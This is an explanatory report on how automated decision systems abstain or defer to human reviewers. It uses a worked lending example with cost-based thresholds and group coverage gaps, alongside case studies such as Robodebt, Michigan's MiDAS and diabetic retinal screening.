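# Deciding who gets an automated decision and who does not: setting, sharing and auditing abstention in high-stakes systems

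## What it means for an automated system to abstain

An automated system abstains when it gives no decision on a case, whatever happens to the case next. Lenders, hospitals and benefit offices use automated systems to decide large numbers of cases, such as whether an applicant gets a loan or whether a scan shows a tumour. These systems usually rely on a classifier, a statistical model that developers fit to past cases with known outcomes and then apply to new ones. An abstaining classifier can decline to give an answer, whereas an ordinary classifier gives one for every input, however odd or borderline.

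Engineers have studied abstention since the 1950s, under names such as "selective classification" and "the reject option". Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, compares it to what philosophers call suspension of judgment, and points out that people already expect it of human experts. Specialists who admit when they don't know and ask a colleague are often better at their work than those who don't.

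### Abstention, deferral, refusal and denial

Deferral is a form of abstention in which the system passes the case to a named alternative, usually a human reviewer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, insisted on the distinction because in most institutions someone must eventually decide every case, and that person makes mistakes too. They imagine a melanoma detector that does badly on unpigmented tumours and so passes them to a doctor who does even worse, in which case it would be better to use the detector's answer, even though it is unreliable.

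One example is TOTAL, the algorithm that scores most applications for home loan insurance from the US Federal Housing Administration. According to *TOTAL Scorecard*, the US housing department's page on the system, TOTAL returns either "Accept" or "Refer", and "Refer" means that a human underwriter must assess the loan. Lenders may not reject an applicant on the score alone. Because TOTAL has no "deny" result, it refers both doubtful and plainly weak applications to a human underwriter.

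In other set-ups, a person decides every case and the model only advises. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement. Abstention there means withholding an uncertain prediction from the official, who then decides unaided. Under the alternative, selective friction, the official sees the prediction with a warning.

The term "refusal" applies to language models. A chatbot refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, either because of uncertainty or because a rule forbids it. A rule can apply regardless of uncertainty, so a model may decline to state a dangerous dose even when it could do so correctly.

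Denying an applicant credit is a decision. American regulations call it "adverse action" and define it as refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested, with an exception for counteroffers (eCFR). A denied applicant can at least ask for the reasons, but if the system abstains, the applicant has no decision yet and so no reasons for one.

A loan application that the system marks "pending" and nobody ever decides is hard to classify. The model has certainly abstained, but it has deferred only if someone was going to review the application. If the queue has no reviewer, the deferral exists only in the system's design. The applicant then receives neither a loan nor an explanation, even though the lender has not denied the application.

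American law does not let a lender leave a completed credit application undecided indefinitely. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the federal consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, gives the lender 30 days to tell the applicant of an approval, a counteroffer or adverse action. If the applicant still has information to supply, the lender may instead send a written notice asking for it by a reasonable date. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, recognises that a score may fall in a "gray band" that leads to neither approval nor denial, and describes a human assessment that then decides the application. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, discusses three situations in which a lender neither approves nor denies an application, namely counteroffers, incomplete applications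 and withdrawn ones, but does not include a model's low confidence. On that reading, a lender that keeps a complete application "pending" for more than 30 days is late in deciding it.

A late decision can harm an applicant almost as much as a denial. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, charged that Biz2Credit promised to process emergency pandemic loans in 10 to 14 business days on average, while tens of thousands of applicants waited more than two months for a final decision. The FTC also said that once the company had obtained a registration number for an application, the applicant could not go to another lender unless Biz2Credit withdrew it. The loan programme ran out of money in May 2021, and some of those waiting got nothing. Biz2Credit settled for $33 million. The delays came from the company's own processing, and the charges did not involve an abstaining model, but an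 applicant left waiting after a model abstained would be in much the same position.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dishonest lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain" and sends them into a convoluted review until they give up. Regulators then see fewer outright denials.

### Confidence, threshold and coverage

A hypothetical example illustrates the remaining terms. A lender receives 10,000 applications a week, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. Its model estimates the probability that each applicant will repay.

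Confidence is the system's estimate of the probability that its decision is right. If the model estimates a 90% chance of repayment, the system would approve with 90% confidence; if it estimates 15%, the system would deny with 85% confidence. The threshold is the level of confidence below which the system abstains. This lender has set it at 80%, a choice that should depend on what a wrong decision costs compared with a review. This threshold creates two cut-offs on the repayment estimate, as Madras and colleagues show: approve at 80% or more, deny at 20% or less, and abstain in between. Some researchers, including Sargeant and colleagues, instead set the threshold on entropy, a measure of doubt that runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (a coin toss). With only two possible answers, this picks out the same cases, and 80% confidence corresponds to about 0.72 bits.

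| Per week | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Decided by the system | 7,200 | 1,500 | 8,700 |
| Withheld | 800 (10%) | 500 (25%) | 1,300 (13%) |
| Errors among decided cases | 288 (4%) | 120 (8%) | 408 (4.7%) |
| Withheld cases it would have got wrong | 240 (30%) | 180 (36%) | 420 (32%) |
| Withheld cases it would have got right | 560 | 320 | 880 |

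An error here means approving someone who would default or denying someone who would repay. A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides. It is 87% overall, but 90% for group A and 75% for group B. The causes of this gap may lie in the data, the model or the applicants' circumstances. Selective error is the error rate among the decided cases. The system would have been wrong on 8.3% of applications (6.6% for A, 15% for B) if it had decided them all, but abstaining lowers its selective error to 4.7%.

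The last row of the table counts the needless abstentions, cases that the system would have decided correctly. There are 880, about two-thirds of all abstentions. This is mostly not a defect, because the system withholds cases with confidence between 50% and 80%, and if the confidence figures are accurate, most decisions in that range would have been right. A lender that wants to avoid the errors in this range must also hold up many correct decisions.

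The system could still catch more errors with the same number of abstentions. It would have made 828 errors if it had decided every case. A perfect ranking by confidence would have put all 828 among the 1,300 cases it withholds, but its actual ranking puts only 420 there. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this kind of shortfall the selective-classification gap and trace it to five sources: outcomes that the available information cannot determine, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the population.

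A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. Calibration is easy to confuse with good ranking. The usual ways to fix calibration rescale all the scores but leave their order nearly unchanged, which is why Rabanser and Papernot found that they do little to close the gap. For this lender, such a fix would change how many cases fall below 80% but hardly change which cases rank lowest. A system can also be calibrated for applicants as a whole but not within one group, in which case a single threshold requires higher actual accuracy for some people than for others.

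### What more data would and would not fix

Textbooks divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing predicted. For example, a loan applicant with a steady job may lose it next spring, and nothing in the file can show that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and by the standard definition more data would remove it. Schuster links these to two reasons for abstaining. An ambiguous case, which resembles past repayers and past defaulters about equally, tends to involve aleatoric uncertainty, while an outlier, which resembles nothing in the training data, tends to involve epistemic uncertainty.

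*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduces. All the training cases come from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In a second region, a hidden switch fixes every outcome. No number of cases from the first region reveals anything about the second, but a single observation from the second reveals how the switch is set. Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: chance, ignorance that more of the same data removes, and ignorance that only data from a different source removes.

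To apply this to lending, suppose a lender has only ever lent to salaried employees and a seasonal worker applies. Data from another million salaried loans will not help the lender much with this application, though data from a few loans to seasonal workers might. Real records rarely exclude a group entirely, but Young shows that having very little of the right data is not much better than having none. If one record in a thousand comes from a seasonal worker, the lender needs on the order of a thousand records before it learns anything useful about this group.

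*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) says that uncertainty should be called reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more cases, more facts about each case or a richer model. A reviewer who receives a deferred case may well resolve the doubt by asking for bank statements, which add facts, but rereading the same file adds only a second opinion. Sargeant and colleagues observe that when the doubt is about whether someone will lose their job next spring, the reviewer cannot predict this any better than the model could.

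### Two ways to produce an abstention

The lender uses the simpler method, in which the model computes an answer for every application and a separate rule releases or withholds it by comparing the confidence with the threshold. Schuster calls this "attached" abstention because the rule is added to a model that developers did not train to abstain. The check can also run before the model, which works well for screening out inputs unlike anything in the training data. In another variant, the system withholds answers for a fixed share of cases, such as the least certain 10%. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but the confidence required for an automated answer then changes with the mix of applications.

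The second method makes abstention one of the answers. Developers label some training examples "insufficient evidence" and train the model to give that answer alongside yes and no. Chandrasekaran (2026) built such a model in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, with the answers YES, NO and TBD. Its data were mostly pairs of sentences. The label is YES if the first sentence supports the second, NO if it contradicts it, and TBD if it leaves the question open. For example, a pair is labelled TBD if the first sentence says a manager approved one project and the second says the manager approved all of them, because the first does not establish the second.

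The model gave the right label on 82.6% of 44,597 test examples. It did worst on TBD. Of the 14,064 examples that called for TBD, it answered yes or no on 2,872 (about a fifth), and it labelled nearly as many clear cases TBD. Forcing the same model to answer only YES or NO cut its score from 0.83 to 0.49 on a scale that weights the three answers equally. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because a model that can't answer TBD will get the third of examples where TBD is correct wrong. The examples were also sentence pairs, which are very different from loan files, so the results may not carry over to lending.

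The methods differ in who decides when the system should abstain. A manager can quickly change the abstention rate by adjusting a confidence threshold. If abstention is a trained answer, the people who labelled the examples have already decided what counts as too little evidence, and changing that standard requires new labels and a new model. The two methods can also be combined. Chandrasekaran added a confidence threshold to the trained answers, and at 90% coverage the score on the remaining cases rose to 0.86.

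### Abstention as a resource

Each week the lender's abstentions keep the system from making 420 wrong decisions. They also use up review capacity, which is the number of withheld cases that human reviewers can decide properly in a given period. This lender's reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a week, but the lender sends them 1,300.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) states that the review queue will grow without end unless the arrival rate times the abstention rate, divided by the reviewers' combined capacity, stays below 1. The lender's ratio is 10,000 × 0.13 ÷ 1,000, or 1.3, so its backlog grows by 300 files a week. If reviewers take files in order of arrival, a new file waits more than 30 days by the fifteenth week, and the lender has unintentionally created the undecided "pending" application. The paper proposes tolerating a slightly higher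 error rate until the abstentions fit the capacity.

For the lender that would mean deciding 300 more cases a week by machine, and somebody has to choose which 300. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested several ways of choosing which cases people review, with human review available for 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them. One score combined the stakes of the decision with how much the human reviewer was likely to add. In one of three settings, it beat a score based only on the stakes at every budget. It led or tied at most budgets in the second setting and had no consistent advantage in the third, a control. So the best rule depends on the task, and the model's own uncertainty is only one candidate. Setting the lender's 80% threshold is also a choice about which cases get human review, even if whoever set it was thinking only about errors. Under that threshold, group B submits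 20% of the applications and receives 38% of the abstentions.

It is not obvious whether people benefit when a system abstains and a human decides their case instead. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a study of how to ration human effort in reviewing conference papers, warns that a biased AI signal can leave some groups' work with less human scrutiny. Sargeant and colleagues have the opposite worry about consumer credit, where applicants from under-represented groups go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer handles their file.

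The same review queue can protect some applicants and burden others. Some of the lender's 420 caught errors involve creditworthy people whom the system would have turned down. A careful second look protects them, provided that the reviewer gets it right. Others involve people who would have received loans they could not repay, and they may not feel protected. The 880 needless abstentions include people whom the system would have approved on the spot. They face a delay, perhaps a request for more documents, and at best get the answer they would have had on the first day.

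## Deciding how certain a system must be before it acts

The lender in the example requires 80% confidence before its system decides a case. It can derive that figure from the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of a review, using C. K. Chow's 1970 rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule as a theorem that the system should abstain when the expected loss from its answer is at least as large as the cost of abstaining. The proof is that the system's choice in one case does not affect the cost of any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost in each case also gives the lowest expected total.

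### The lender's threshold

A wrong decision costs this lender 10 units, and handling a review costs 1. Its reviewers err on 10% of cases and their errors also cost 10, so the full cost of a deferral is 1 + (0.10 × 10) = 2. If r is the probability that the system's answer is wrong, an automated decision costs 10 × r on average. The lender should therefore defer when

10 × r > 2, which means r > 0.20.

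A 20% chance of error is the same thing as 80% confidence.

If the system decided all 10,000 applications in a week, its 828 errors would cost 8,280. With the threshold in place, the 408 errors among the decided cases cost 4,080 and the 1,300 deferrals cost 2,600, for a total of 6,680. The lender saves 1,600 a week. Wrong decisions fall from 828 to 538, including 130 made by the reviewers.

These totals assume that somebody reviews all 1,300 files, but this lender's reviewers can handle only 1,000. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that when reviews are limited, the cheapest policy uses them on the cases with the largest expected saving. Since all errors cost this lender the same, those are the files with the lowest confidence, and the system would decide the 300 files nearest to 80%. This loses fairly little, because withholding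 a file at 80% confidence prevents only a fifth of an automated error on average, compared with half an error at 50%. Chow described the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that each further cut in errors takes more abstentions than the last.

Reviewers may be worse than the model, as in the melanoma example from Madras and colleagues. Chow's rule can allow for this by including the reviewers' errors in the cost of a deferral. If they got 20% of files wrong, a deferral would cost 3 and the system should abstain only above a 30% chance of error. If they got 40% wrong, a deferral would cost 5 and the system should never abstain, because a system with two possible answers is never more than 50% likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues also give a test that needs no cost figures. Deferral raises accuracy only if the reviewers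 are right more often than the model on the deferred cases. The lender's model would be right on 68% of the withheld files, so reviewers who are right on 90% pass easily. But the lender must measure the 90% on withheld files, since reviewers may do worse on these than on ordinary ones.

Chow's rule also needs confidence figures accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that they need not be more accurate than that. With a cut-off of 80%, for example, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the difficulty when it objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

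Yu and colleagues tested the simple rule on a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They compared it with a more elaborate method that estimated the chance of error from six kinds of signal. The elaborate method was slightly better at ranking the likely errors, but the simple rule cost less, at 0.416 units a day against 0.567. The elaborate method beat the simple rule on only six of 12 other prediction models. A well-calibrated confidence score may therefore be enough while conditions stay familiar. At ten other river stations, the system's check for unfamiliar data flagged every case, so the system sent them all to review.

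### Whose costs count

So far every wrong decision has cost 10. But a wrong approval loses the lender money, while a wrong denial mostly hurts the applicant, and there is no reason for the two to cost the same. Let p be the probability that the applicant will repay. Approving then costs (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong approval, and denying costs p times the cost of a wrong denial. A review costs 1 plus a tenth of the expected cost of whichever mistake the reviewer might make. Choosing the cheapest of the three at each value of p gives these cut-offs:

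| Cost of a wrong approval | Cost of a wrong denial | Deny if chance of repayment is below | Send to a reviewer | Approve if chance of repayment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20% | 20–80% | 80% |
| 10 | 2 | 71% | 71–87% | 87% |
| 10 | 20 | 11% | 11–73% | 73% |

A lender that counts only its own losses might put the cost of a wrong denial at 2, for the interest it gives up. Its system would automatically deny an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying. If the lender also counts what the applicant loses, and puts the total at 20, the system automatically denies only applicants whose chance of default is at least about 89%, and it sends a much wider range of applicants to reviewers.

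A single confidence threshold cannot reflect this difference. In the river example, Yu and colleagues assumed a loss of 100 for missing a dangerously warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should defer a "safe" prediction when its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%.

The lender has to choose which costs to count, because Chow's mathematics does not determine them, and the lender has an incentive to leave out costs that fall on other people. The cost of 1 for a review, for example, covers the reviewer's time but not the applicant's wait. If waiting costs the applicant another 1, a deferral costs 3 and, with both kinds of error at 10 again, the system should abstain only above a 30% chance of error. Counting applicants' losses can therefore lead to more abstention or less, depending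 on whether wrong denials or delays hurt them more.

### The argument for restraint

The calculation treats each error as a separate event with a known cost. There is a general argument that this understates the harm of unwarranted confidence:

1. Institutions act on a system's answers, so a wrong answer becomes a denied loan or a demand for money.
2. The same rule decides every similar case, so its errors repeat.
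3. The people affected have trouble noticing such errors and getting them reversed.
4. Abstaining keeps open an option that is better than acting on a doubtful answer.

If all four premises are true, a confident error does more harm than it appears to in any single case, and the institution should require more certainty before the system acts. The last is the most doubtful because it depends on what happens to a case after the system abstains.

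Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that automated decisions can repeat the same mistake widely and that the reasons for it are hard to see. Human employers make different mistakes from one another, so a candidate whom one overlooks may appeal to another. If many employers use the same hiring algorithm, it may reject the same candidate at all of them. The reasons for a rejection are hard to see because a tiny change in the input can reverse a model's prediction in a way that no human would expect.

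### The right to be an exception

Developers usually fit models to do well on average, so every model fails for some people. Nobody can list these people in advance, because a lender that knew which applicants its model misjudged would correct the model. The causes of these failures include overly simple models and changes in the population, and they overlap with the causes of the selective-classification gap. Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right in response to these failures.

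Under the proposed right, a decision-maker may not assume that a rule suits a person just because the rule is accurate overall. Before inflicting a serious harm, it must take enough care to rule out that this person is an exception. How much care is enough depends on three factors.

Individualization is the amount of relevant information about the person that the rule uses. A loan model that uses an applicant's occupation, age and address is more individualized than one that uses only age and address. But more detail does not always help. If a medical model compares each patient with similar past patients, adding a full history of height and weight leaves fewer similar patients, and so less evidence for the prediction.

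Some uncertainty remains no matter how much information a rule uses. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that decides at birth whether to confine someone for life, based on a prediction that they will commit murder. Even if the rule used every fact available that day, it could still be too uncertain to justify confinement.

The more harm a decision could cause, the more individualization and certainty the decision-maker needs. A trivial decision may need little of either, while a grave one may need more certainty than any model can offer. Cen and Raghavan point to existing legal tests of harm, such as the "significant effects" standard in European data-protection law, but do not provide a scale of their own.

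A person can invoke the right without proving that the decision was wrong, which is often impossible. A defendant who is denied bail, for example, can never show that they would have turned up for trial. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right every time, even when the sentence happened to be correct. Cen and Raghavan want the decision-maker to have to show that it took enough care. They argue that a decision-maker that took due care has respected the right even if it made a mistake, which is their answer to the worry that everyone who dislikes a decision will claim to be an exception.

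Chow's rule can conflict with this right because it combines the lender's savings and the applicant's risk in one sum, so a high enough review cost can justify a harsh decision on weak evidence. Cen and Raghavan would not accept that justification for a serious harm. Their right also covers only decisions that harm someone, which supports requiring more certainty before a denial than before an approval. It does not specify the level of certainty the lender should use.

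### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for social security overpayments. The software spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights in question and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. According to the Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the person then had to explain any discrepancy. If they did not, the government decided they owed a debt.

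Someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, has an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging therefore makes the person's truthful reports of earning nothing look false. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by an expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry, adds that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

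By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week based on these inferences, according to the law magazine LSJ. The Federal Court found that the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count debts that had no proper legal basis, so they do not show how many of the people had been overpaid.

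Many people who received the notices were vulnerable and poorly placed to understand or contest the claim, as the Federal Court of Australia observed in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Officials had much less excuse, because government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014 and a tribunal rejected it in many cases while the scheme was running. The third premise therefore needs qualifying, since an institution can have ample warning of its errors and carry on.

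Reversing the errors was slow and only partly possible. By the 2021 settlement, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, and it agreed to pay another A$112 million. A Royal Commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, then published documents that supported an allegation of deliberate or reckless misconduct by officials. The case settled again before that allegation went to trial, and in 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million more. The new settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

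For many other people in the same class action, the government calculated debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. It could have done better by requiring such evidence in every case and asserting no debt without it.

Robodebt only partly supports the argument. The software applied a fixed formula and produced no confidence figure to compare with a threshold. Much of the fault lay in breaking the law and ignoring warnings, which a threshold would not have prevented. But the scheme closely fits Cen and Raghavan's account, because it caused serious harm with a rule that left out each person's fortnightly earnings, the most relevant fact about them.

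### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). When MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Failing to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post led to a finding of intentional fraud, although MiDAS had no means of judging intent. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person denied any intent.

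Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits when the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it. The agency concluded that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. An agency examiner had opened her file, so the case was not purely automated, but the finding was still based on her failure to reply. If people did not pay such demands, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

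The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

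The 93% error rate often given in news reports comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency refunded more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

In most reversals, the person had not been entitled to the benefits but had not intended to cheat. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported, partway through the review, that 72% of reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures. The 85% is therefore best read as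 the share of findings that the agency could not support.

The better option was to recover the overpayment without accusing anyone of fraud until someone had looked into intent. A consultant had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make fraud findings, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounted in 2021.

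A human fallback is not necessarily a good one, since 44% of the investigators' findings were reversed on review. Investigators did much better than the computer alone, but the agency may have sent them different kinds of case, so the difference does not measure the effect of human review. An investigator would be an improvement on MiDAS by the test that Yu and colleagues propose, but that is a very low bar for an accusation of fraud.

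The courts did not hold the agency's supervisors personally liable. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money. It held that no clearly established law forbade the agency's forms, but did not decide whether they were constitutional. An appeal is a weak safeguard if people do not know they need one, and the district court had found that many learned of the demands only after the deadline had passed.

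### When people see a confident wrong answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants that cast doubt on whether institutions can rely on a person to catch a system's errors, as they often do. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so following its advice could not be a sensible use of a reliable tool.

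In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prepared AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with it. Yet people with the AI were more confident, averaging 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

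The later experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one, and did neither if they declined. Under Chow's rule, a participant should then answer only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payments at every question, those with AI access declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right, losing about six cents a question on average. Paid participants with AI access consulted the AI less often and got more answers right than unpaid ones, but they still declined far less often than people without AI, who declined 41%.

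The last experiment showed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines and workplace software often do. Without payments, people declined 35% of questions when they had no AI and 1% when they had it. Of the five experiments, this one is closest to the situation of a reviewer whose screen displays the model's recommendation.

The results suggest that when a system guesses, as language models often do, it can remove the doubt that would otherwise have led a person to catch the error. They do not show how large the effect would be in a loan office, because all the questions were film trivia, the sums were tiny, and nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Professional reviewers also have files they can check, whereas most participants had little to rely on besides memory and the AI.

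### When restraint is worth its cost

The argument for restraint holds under a condition that follows from Chow's rule. Let r be the system's chance of error, e the chance that the fallback gets the same case wrong, and H the harm of a wrong decision. Abstaining is better when

(r − e) × H > cost of handling + cost of waiting.

Withholding a case is justified only if the fallback's reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the harm an error would do, outweighs the added work and delay. For the lender, if waiting does no harm, this means (r − 0.10) × 10 > 1, which gives the 20% threshold again. If nobody reviews the withheld cases, there is no fallback, so this condition cannot justify withholding them.

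How much a delay harms someone depends on whether they have money to live on in the meantime. Someone suspected of fraud usually loses little from a longer investigation, as long as the agency keeps paying them. Someone who has just lost a job and claims benefits has no money until the agency decides. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) faced this second problem in 2020. WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) says that the agency's leaders asked the governor's office to choose whether to pay quickly and risk overpaying. Auditors later estimated that it had overpaid $3.9 billion in pandemic claims. The agency replied in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to rush money to people in need. The reasons for caution in accusing people of fraud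 therefore do not justify the same caution in paying them.

An institution can also use uncertainty as a pretext for withholding a decision, as the hypothetical lender in *Confidential Guardian* does. This is harder when the threshold follows from published costs, because an outsider can ask why the system withheld a decision when its certainty was above the threshold.

The lender's applicants are in much the same position as the benefit claimants, since they have no loan while they wait. Deferring the 1,300 files saves 1,600 units a week, or about 1.23 per file. Once the average wait does an applicant more harm than that, the lender would do less harm by letting the system decide all of them, even with its errors. As the backlog grows, waits could become that harmful even if nobody changes the threshold.

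## Finding out who receives the abstentions, and why

The lender applies the same 80% threshold to everyone, but its system withholds a decision from 10% of applicants in group A and 25% in group B. Those rates alone aren't enough to tell whether real uncertainty about group B's cases justifies the higher rate or whether applicants are waiting unnecessarily.

### Measuring the gap

The weekly totals give three figures for each group.

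| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate (withheld cases as a share of all cases) | 800 of 8,000, or 10% | 500 of 2,000, or 25% |
| Selective error (errors as a share of decided cases) | 288 of 7,200, or 4% | 120 of 1,500, or 8% |
| Needless abstentions as a share of the cases the model would have got right | 560 of 7,472, or 7.5% | 320 of 1,700, or 18.8% |

The abstention rate is the easiest measure to calculate, because it requires only the system's log and each applicant's group. It shows the lender who has to wait, but not whether the wait prevented any mistakes. If the system decided every case, it would get 15% of B's applications wrong and 6.6% of A's, so it makes sense to abstain somewhat more often on B. A low rate is not always a good sign, because a model that makes wrong predictions about a group with high confidence will rarely abstain on it.

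Selective error excludes everyone whose case the system withheld, so a lender could bring B's selective error close to zero by deciding only the few easiest B applications and sending the rest to the queue. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, therefore report error rates together with a coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the group that the system decides least often. The lender's gap is 87% − 75%, or 12 points. Selective error also combines wrong approvals and wrong denials, so two groups with the same selective error could suffer quite different harms.

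The third measure comes closest to what an applicant might complain about. Among people whose cases the model would have got right, those in group B are 2.5 times as likely to have to wait. The lender can only estimate this figure because it has no outcomes for rejected applicants. To do so, it must keep a record of the answers the system withheld. The measure also leaves out the benefit to B. With the same threshold for both groups, abstaining catches 60% of the errors the system would have made on B's applications (180 of 300) but only 45% of those on A's (240 of 528).

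### Retinal images that are too poor to grade

Diabetes can damage the retina, so screening programmes regularly photograph patients' eyes to look for early signs. The grader, whether a person or a computer, abstains when a photograph is too blurred or dark to grade, so the patient gets no result from it.

The clearest figures by age come from human readers. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (Bursell, Fonda and colleagues, 2018) covers 53,998 patients in a US teleophthalmology programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Optometrists graded the images remotely, under ophthalmologists' supervision. They could not grade the images of 6.8% of patients under 50, 11.4% of those in their fifties, 19.3% of those in their sixties and 31.8% of those aged 70 and over. The rate also rose from 8.1% of patients in their first year of diabetes to 19.9% of those who had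 had it for more than ten years. Eye disease was most common among patients who had had diabetes longest, so the patients least likely to get a result were at high risk.

Human graders also judged the images in UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* (Warwick, Curran and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants with an ungradable image in at least one eye were older, lived in more deprived areas and were more likely to be male and non-White. The graders did not know the participants' characteristics, so prejudice is an unlikely explanation. But participants with ungradable images also had more illnesses, and the comparison does not separate the effects of deprivation or ethnicity from those of age and poor health.

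AI and human graders have trouble with many of the same eyes, because a cataract or a small pupil spoils the photograph, but they don't always abstain on the same images. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 studies from clinical practice. In one of them, the AI called more images ungradable than retinal specialists did, and specialists who checked the images it referred thought only 64% needed referral. *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model for chronic eye disease* reports the same tendency. In 11 of its 231 patients, the AI called one eye ungradable and the human auditor disagreed. All 231 described themselves as Caucasian, so the study cannot show whether needless abstentions are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

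Other AI graders abstain too little. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that the AI at an Indian community health centre graded 99.5% of eyes, while human graders graded 92.7%. The human graders could not grade 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The AI graded 46 of those 50, including all 21 with cataracts, so patients with cataracts received results from photographs that trained people could not read.

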